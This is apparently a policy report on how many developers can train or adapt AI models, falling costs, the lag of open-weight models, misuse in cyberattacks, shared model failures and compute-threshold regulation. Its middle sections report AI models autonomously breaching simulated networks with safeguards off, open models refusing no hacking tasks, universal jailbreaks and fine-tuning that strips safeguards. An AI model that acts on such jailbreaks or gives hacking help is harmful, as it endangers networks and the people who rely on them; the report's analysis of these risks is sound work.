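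Somewhere between 3,000 and 33,000 people can use route 2, including the leaders' staff. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 12 developers with a model that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, five of them the leaders. That is the minimum number of developers, and the OECD's 47 developers of language models are a rough maximum. Technical staff at each follower range from about 200 people (the names on DeepSeek's V3 report) to about 675 (three-quarters of Z.ai's employees). MiniMax and Z.ai each spend several hundred million dollars a year.

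Nobody has counted the developers on route 3, but their number can be roughly estimated from the number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $160,000 at the prices used earlier. If these developers average as many models each as those on the 10²⁵ list, there are about 120 of them. Olmo 3 and Trinity Large each had just under 70 credited contributors, and teams of that size at 120 developers would total around 10⁴ people. The upper figure, 10⁴ organisations, is a guess at how many universities and software companies could take this route if they wanted to.

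The estimate for route 4 starts from uploads to Hugging Face, which counted about 234,000 derivatives of Alibaba's and Google's models. If real fine-tunes make up the same share as for IBM's Granite 3.1 (five in 18), there are about 65,000 of them. Assuming an average of five per uploader, 13,000 people made them, and if ten people fine-tune privately for each one who publishes, the total is about 143,000. The ceiling assumes that a different person made each of the 3.2 million models on the site and that at least as many people keep theirs private. The organisation figures assume about ten such people in each organisation.

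Downloads are a weaker guide, though the 851,000 or so models with more than 200 downloads in 2025 suggest that many have some use.

The cost of fine-tuning varies more than any other figure in the table. The cheapest example in the fine-tuning section cost $7. *Thomson* (2026) reports that continued training of a large existing model took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, which would cost about $350,000 at an assumed $4 an hour. Realigning the values of a smaller model in the same project took 49 chip-hours.

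The estimate for route 5 is the least certain. The lower figure is roughly the number of people who write software, since almost any of them could write the loop that runs an agent. The upper figure includes people who could describe an agent in ordinary language and let a platform build it. Making an agent takes much less skill than making one that a hospital could rely on, and the number of people who could make a reliable one may be closer to the number for route 4.

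### Why there are more models than developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list of those trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Once a company has the cluster and staff for one large run, it can do another a few months later. Companies also sell models of different sizes and kinds, so Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet are separate entries, as are OpenAI's video generator Sora and its language models. The count is cumulative, so GPT-4 stays on the list even though it is no longer a frontier model.

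The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's R1, which is V3 with more post-training, as the same model as V3. Counting every version that a company sells would give a much larger number from the same few companies.

The number of large models can rise while the number of frontier developers stays stable. In Epoch AI's central projection, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 235 by 2030, more than doubling every year. The number of new models each year that use over a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by only 11 per cent annually, reaching 11 in 2030. More models pass the fixed threshold mainly because the largest runs have grown far beyond it.

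The number of models also grew at a lower compute threshold. Epoch AI found two models above 10²³ FLOP released in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023.

### Two forecasts and the models known so far

For its May 2025 projection, Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the sizes of other models would be spread below the largest much as they had been since 2010, with some adjustment for crowding near the top. The central case needs a $200 billion cluster by 2030. The projected count for 2030 is 61 if investment stalls at $30 billion and 528 if it reaches $1 trillion.

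A month earlier, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that there would be 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Both forecasts also cover the end of 2026, so readers can check them against the models with public compute estimates.

| Forecast | Threshold | Expected by the end of 2026 | Range | Models with a public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
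| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 30 | 10–80 | At least 4 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 | 12–38 | At least 4 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 | 51–119 | At least 37 |

The four models above 10²⁶ are Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but this list is uncertain. Epoch AI labelled its figures for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 "speculative", which means they could be wrong by a factor of 30, according to its database notes. A newer Epoch AI table gives no compute figure for Claude Opus 4.

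Both forecasts appear far too high, but the count may be low mainly because of secrecy, since the same table has no compute figure for most closed models released in 2026. If each of the five leading developers had completed two to four runs of this size, which is a guess, the true number would be 10 to 20, in the lower part of both ranges.

Some evidence suggests the number will be low. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies used much of their computing power in 2025 for experiments, to find good methods before paying for another enormous run. Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it clearly better than smaller rivals. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even OpenAI's flagship model would not count towards either 10²⁶ forecast.

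At 10²⁵ FLOP the forecast looks more reasonable. Besides the 37 models in the table, Epoch AI listed 22 in mid-2025 that it could not rule out. European rules provide another rough check, because they require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Irish research group AIAL, suggests that about 59 models should have a summary, excluding those with a 2027 deadline. Even if all 59 were above 10²⁵ FLOP and none was on Epoch AI's earlier list, the total would be 92, within Kumar and Manning's range. Some strong models also fall just below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

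### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Frontier models are getting more expensive to build, but any given level of model performance is getting cheaper to reach, partly because chips are improving. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. People who rent chips may not benefit immediately, since rental prices rose in early 2026.

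Better algorithms reduce training costs more than better chips do. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress in training methods works out at about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with better chips, this makes training a model to a given standard about five times cheaper each year. An older example shows a similar pace. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

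Released weights have a more sudden effect. Once a developer publishes them, no one else has to pay to train a model to that level of performance. This can happen years before better chips and algorithms would have made the training affordable.

The cost of running a model has fallen quickly as well. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to put models through three standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the lowest available price, then fitted

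log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *β*₂ × time

The last coefficient, *β*₂, measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. One estimate excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cares only about those two things would not choose it. In that estimate, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. With every model included, it fell about half as fast.

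Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of better algorithms on prices from that of competition. Any company can host these models, so they sell at close to cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the remaining fall in price was about threefold a year. The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, fell 31-fold a year, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest scores.

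Epoch AI's summary of its research gives a much wider range, 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. Gundlach and colleagues think earlier estimates of this kind were higher partly because they compared prices per token. A reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive to use because it writes so many tokens. For the same reason, the cost of running a typical new model on these tests stayed flat or rose.

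### Wider access and higher performance

In Pilz and colleagues' model, a given level of performance gets cheaper over time (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The growth rates above show how large these two effects could be. In the table, "effective compute" means compute adjusted for better algorithms. The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that the cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

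| | Now | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching today's $100 million model (access effect) | $100 million | $3.7 million |
| Effective compute from a $100 million run (performance effect) | 1 | 27 |
| Effective compute of a leader that keeps raising its budget | 1 | 330 |

Two years from now, a developer will be able to do for $3.7 million what costs $100 million today. By then, a leading developer that started at $100 million and kept raising its budget will have 330 times as much effective compute as the smaller one. Actual budgets have grown at least this fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

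The leader's model isn't necessarily 330 times as useful. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as how well a model predicts text, from capabilities, meaning what it can do in the world. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly, so it is hard to forecast when a small developer will be able to afford a particular one. They also note that a slight lead can be very valuable in direct competition, such as financial trading. A trading firm with the second-best model may gain little from it, even if it is far better than last year's best.

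### How far behind the followers are

| Comparison | Lag | Date of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, many tests combined | 3 months | October 2025 |
| The same comparison | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking skills (UK AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months | August 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | September 2026 |
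| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that run on one gaming card behind the frontier | 6–12 months | August 2025 |

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British figure, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects most of the others. The newest measurements suggest that the lag varies by task and is longer than four months for some of the more demanding ones.

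Four months may also be too short overall. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's combined index. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Comparing individual models gives a similar lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi was between five and eight months behind, with wide margins of error.

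*How far behind are open models?* also finds a wider gap on private tests, which developers can't see in advance, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from faulty testing, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly. Edwards and Emberson add that closed developers have stronger models they haven't released. Open models seem to lag the best model on sale by four to eight months, and the best model in existence by longer.

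The home-computer figure is more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement. Epoch AI looked at models that fit on a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500. It warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer. It also wrote that models which run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people. Billions can get the files, but far fewer own a $2,500 graphics card.

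### What a two-year-old capability costs today

In November 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, its flagship general-purpose model at the time. It scored 129 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has been free to download since August 2025, scored 141. The difference is larger than the margins of error.

| Way of getting GPT-4o's performance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Train GPT-4o, at the prices used earlier | $61 million |
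| Train an equally good model from scratch today | $2 million–$8 million |
| Download one | Nothing |
| Run it on a rented data-centre chip | $2 an hour |
| Run a smaller one at home | About $2,500 for the graphics card |

The $61 million assumes Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, which is a rough inference from test scores. Two years of progress at the rates above would reduce the $61 million to a little over $2 million. The $8 million is the cost of the final training run for gpt-oss-120b at the same prices. Matching GPT-4o would probably cost less, since gpt-oss-120b is the better model. A developer would also have to pay for experiments, which could multiply either figure several times.

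Running the downloaded model is simple by comparison. Its roughly 120 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes at four bits each, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters and scored 145, is a better guide to what a home computer can run. A model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory.

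Paying for access to a model instead of running it has also become cheaper. If the cheapest adequate model for a job cost a company $10,000 a month in late 2024, Gundlach and colleagues' trend implies that the same job would now cost $100 to $400 a month. Their data end in 2025, before chip rental prices rose, so the saving may be somewhat smaller.

These replacements do not match GPT-4o in every way. GPT-4o also worked with images and speech, while gpt-oss-120b handles only text, and small models tend to know fewer facts. GPT-4o was also not the best model of late 2024 at every task, because OpenAI had already announced its first reasoning model, o1. As far as the index can measure, the cheap models have now reached the level of early reasoning models too. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores slightly above o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, though the difference is within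 the margin of error.

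## What the pattern means for misuse, shared failures and power

If only a few organisations can train frontier models, dangerous capabilities will generally appear in those organisations' models first, but within a few months people elsewhere can also use such capabilities to cause serious harm. Concentration also creates a risk of shared failures, because many products depend on the same models.

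### New capabilities appear in few places

The best recent evidence comes from hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

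AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in, so the models had to find their own.

Both results came from companies that appear on every list of frontier developers, so AISI knew whose models to test. But it has not yet tested every leading company's models on Zero Energy, so another developer's model may be equally capable. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

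Having few places to test helps only if testers get access early. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that controls on releasing a model don't cover the risks from a company's internal use. Anthropic's researchers were working with Mythos before the company announced it.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should prepare during the period between a capability's first appearance and its spread to everyone else. She calls this period an adaptation buffer.

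Her argument concerns fixed capability levels, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Each level gets cheaper to reach over time, so a government that wanted to restrict one permanently would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed a little less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil made anyone with enough land a suspect.

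Toner would use the buffer to help infrastructure companies improve their security, build defensive tools with the newest models, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these only as examples, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Developers can also lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and better forecasts of upcoming models' capabilities would lengthen it by letting preparation start earlier.

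AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the buffer for hacking at just four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI tested a newer model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, but ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better.

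GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the same lag applies, an open-weight model will match it at hacking between January and April 2027. AISI published the Zero Energy result on December 1, so a defender who first heard about it then would have one to five months before that happens.

Toner acknowledges that this might not be enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could, without warning, make models that are already public much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, and she is less hopeful that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

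A bigger objection is that people often don't use the time they have. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who blames the coming rise in attacks on "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long". Organisations had years to fix many of those. Software makers are moving faster, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but patches protect only the people who install them.

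Toner thinks defenders with the newest models will beat attackers with older ones in some cases, while some people hope they always will. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. Defenders also lose their head start if they lose access to the newest models. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos.

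These objections don't make permanent restriction any easier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a conclusion similar to Toner's in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

### Misuse depends on access

An attacker can use a model that someone else trained, so access to a capable model matters more for misuse than the ability to train one. At least tens of millions of people can get hold of one, compared with the few thousand who could help train a frontier model.

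Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September in several sectors. The attackers combined scaffolds that security professionals had written for testing their own clients' defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". They took the fifth and easiest route to an AI system, using a ready-made scaffold and someone else's model. One of these scaffolds, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

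The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are noisy and so easy to detect for now, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

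This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that only highly capable states would be able to exploit AI fully in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. So far, wide access has increased a familiar kind of harm, which is still serious for a hospital or a small business that has neglected its security.

Keeping a model closed reduces misuse but doesn't stop it, because resellers and fraudulent accounts make it hard for the developer to know who its customers are. Anthropic also says it disrupted an espionage campaign that misused its models in November 2025. Its security researchers expect the scaffold, the code built around a model, to become the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest, because the right scaffold lets a model link the stages of an attack by itself. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point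 that a system's risk comes partly from what people build around the model.

### What open weights add

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards in an open-weight model, and the developer can't see what people do with their copies. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models for harmful tasks. It calls the technical countermeasures immature, though removing dangerous subjects from the pre-training data shows some promise.

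OpenAI assessed the added risk of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained unreleased versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares these versions with rival open models, one of which already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

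Later tests looked at Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports results from SaferAI, a nonprofit, and The Decoder covers a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

| Tester and date | Model | How capable | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, trained for the test | Below OpenAI's o3, and below the company's "High" risk level | Not part of the comparison |
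| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with closed models 4 to 7 months older at hacking | Hardly interfered |
| AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well behind the leading American models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 | Did not block hacking tasks |
| SaferAI, August 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology | Refused none of the risky tasks |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with Mythos 5 on three hacking ranges | Refused none of the tasks |

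By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. But another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can fix a closed model after such a discovery, but people can keep using an old copy of an open one.

OpenAI's finding was reassuring in 2025 but is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its method can also miss a large cumulative rise in capability, because if each developer compares its model with the best one already available, every release can look like a small step. In 15 months, the best open-weight models went from being worse than o3 at hacking to matching Mythos 5.

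The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that for the largest open models, misuse is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Fine-tuning does take both, but the later tests suggest that attackers may not need to do it, since AISI did not have to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers may not need much money either. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. Renting a server that can run a compressed version of a very large open model costs about $20 an hour, which a small criminal group can afford.

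These tests don't measure harm. They measure capability under easy conditions, since no humans defended the simulated networks. The NCSC's report comes closer to measuring harm, but it doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. The added danger from open weights is therefore plausible and growing, but nobody has quantified it yet.

### Why many agents can fail at once

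Suppose a thousand companies each run an agent, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly on any given day. If every agent has a separately built model and the failures are independent, about ten fail on a typical day. The chance that more than 30 fail is less than one in ten million.

Now suppose that the thousand agents share three models, with a third of them on each, and that a failure of the model takes down every agent that uses it. Each model still has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The chance that at least one does is

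1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent

so on about 11 days a year, at least a third of the agents fail together.

| | Average number failing per day | Chance that at least 300 fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent models | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 3 independent models | 10 | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 3 models, a third of each one's failures from a common cause | 10 | 2.3% | 1 in 300 |

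The average is the same in every row, so a company that looks only at its own agent would notice no difference, but a hospital system or a payments network would, because it can handle ten failures a day much more easily than several hundred at once. The last row also shows why it matters whether the three models are independent. They might fail together because one cloud company hosts more than one of them, or because they all learned the same weakness from similar data.

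Researchers call this dependence on shared models algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. They showed that a scoring method can look like the best choice for each decision-maker, yet leave society worse off when everyone uses it than if they used a variety of less accurate methods, because they all make the same mistakes.

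Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong, though neither company had announced any connection. A customer who buys from two suppliers for safety may be getting less variety than expected.

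Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer ranked real CVs with a randomly selected language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used the same model and ranked people identically, 75 per cent would get none. Using different models therefore greatly reduces the share of applicants rejected everywhere, but much less than independent judgments would. Some of the 20 per cent may have been unsuited to the job, in which case rejecting them was not a shared error.

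This problem of choosing a baseline affects other results too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors always moved together. But two careful human forecasters would also be wrong together whenever something unlikely happened. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how one assumes independent models would behave and on which models and questions one includes.

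Distillation may spread security flaws as well as skills. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that weaknesses in a large model can pass unnoticed to every smaller model that learns from it. The jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro spread more directly, because any product built on either model has the same weakness unless its builder adds separate protection.

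A supplier can also cut off many users at once without any technical fault. The American order on Mythos affected foreign users together, whatever they had built on it. In December 2026, Anthropic said it would block every customer from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. The rule may well be sensible, but security researchers who depended on Claude for this would all have had to find a replacement at the same time. Central control also has an advantage, because a repair to a hosted model can reach every product that uses it just as quickly.

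### Whether concentration or wide access is worse

The companies that are easiest to watch also decide who gets the strongest models. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article republished by ChinaTechNews, describes some critics' main fear, which is that automation will move vast sums from ordinary workers to a handful of companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for nationalising the leading laboratories partly for this reason.

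Others worry more about governments. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, warns that extraordinary government intervention in AI would impose severe burdens. Keeping nuclear weapons in few hands took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable only because the weapons require enriched uranium, while using a downloaded model requires nothing as scarce. Lawfare adds that when the rules for official approval are unclear, approval may depend on how well a company gets on with the government.

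People who consider wide access the greater danger reply that a government can at least find a company and make it change what it does. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on access to some capabilities to become increasingly necessary as models improve. Their case is strongest for biological weapons, where one successful attack could be catastrophic and the developer could not take the model back. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He adds that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

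Defenders of open models answer that the same tools protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. AISI lists less dramatic benefits, such as keeping data private and having a model that no supplier can change or withdraw. A company with its own copy of a model would not lose it to an order like the one on Mythos.

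The strength of each side's case depends on the harm. Ordinary good security would stop most of the attacks the NCSC has seen, so those attacks are a weak reason to forbid open models that many people use for good purposes. An engineered disease is different, because vaccines and monitoring take years to prepare and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Toner's preference for delaying some releases makes sense for models with that kind of capability, provided someone uses the delay to prepare.

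Wide access also does less to reduce the power of the leading companies than its supporters hope. The Vox article argues that cheap Chinese models will make it hard for any company to keep the technology or its profits to itself, and these models give customers a way to avoid high prices. But open models come out months after closed models of similar ability, and export controls can still limit who assembles hundreds of thousands of chips, even if they can't stop someone from setting up eight in a basement. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models on sale in June, and still has to pay for the chips to run it.

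## Which builders regulation can reach

Regulators know nearly all the companies that train frontier models, but not who most fine-tuners and agent builders are. An attacker running a downloaded model also has a strong reason to stay anonymous. The laws in place at the end of 2026 largely reflect this difference. They put detailed duties on a few developers, more general duties on businesses that use AI, and hardly any on someone who adapts a model at home.

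### Frontier developers and the compute threshold

Most laws on frontier AI start from a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define and check. A high threshold also automatically leaves out small developers. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before they start it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

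The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the weights against theft.

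The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe two ways to estimate a model's training compute, one from chip time and the other from the model's size and training data. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation. The estimate from its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens is the same.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times as high and add a test of the company's size.

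| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost of a run that size, at the prices used earlier | $16 million | $160 million | $160 million |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
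| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework for its frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a company can be covered before the training run finishes.

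New York's law ended up close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their previous level. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fines alone are unlikely to change what a leading developer does. New York's law may be easier to adjust, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules.

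These laws work well for the five or so companies on every list of frontier developers, but less well for developers just below them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, so whether it crosses the European threshold depends on how much post-training compute DeepSeek adds to the count. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold and below both American ones. A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and be subject only to the lighter American duties. Regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them, since many of the newest leading models have no public compute figure.

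A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. California's technology department must review the definitions annually and recommend changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can itself change the threshold. The center wants Congress to have a federal body define frontier models by their capabilities instead.

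Caputo (2025) raises a more basic doubt about using computing power to predict what a model can do. When developers improved models mainly through larger pre-training runs, a government could see them assembling the chips and roughly predict how capable the model would be. Such predictions become less reliable as progress comes from other sources. The EU and California partly address this by counting a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total computing power, but neither counts the computing power that customers later use to run the model.

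### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development passes a set amount, whatever the size of its latest training run. They reject rules for each model because these depend on technical measures that go out of date, and rules for each use because these fall on everyone who adopts the technology.

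A regulator needs to know about a company's practices as well as its individual models. A company may protect its weights badly, or let an unreleased model run experiments with too little supervision. A rule triggered by a model's release would come too late for either. A spending threshold is harder to avoid than a FLOP threshold, because a company that finds a more efficient training method usually spends the savings on more research.

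If regulation applied to companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on R&D compute, it would cover Anthropic and OpenAI even if they trained smaller models. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million over four quarters, would be exempt.

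Exempting them is awkward because developers like these release the weights that attackers can most easily get. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in SaferAI's tests. A supporter of the proposal could answer that an American law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer whatever criterion it used, and that the big spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability months earlier. But a spending rule would still not cover a small American developer that released a similar model.

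A spending test can also cover the wrong companies. Much of Meta's AI computing goes to choosing what people see in their feeds, and a carmaker might spend heavily on self-driving software. The law would need a second test to separate such spending from work on general-purpose models, and that could bring back some of the technical definitions Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid. Companies could also avoid the spending test by moving research into a partner's accounts.

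SB 53 and the RAISE Act already regulate partly by company, since their heaviest duties depend on the company's revenue. Revenue is an odd measure to use, because a laboratory that spends billions on research and sells nothing would fall below the threshold. A threshold based on spending would cover it.

The White House has gone further by dealing with specific companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. An agreement like this needs no threshold to determine which companies it covers, but it doesn't bind any other company.

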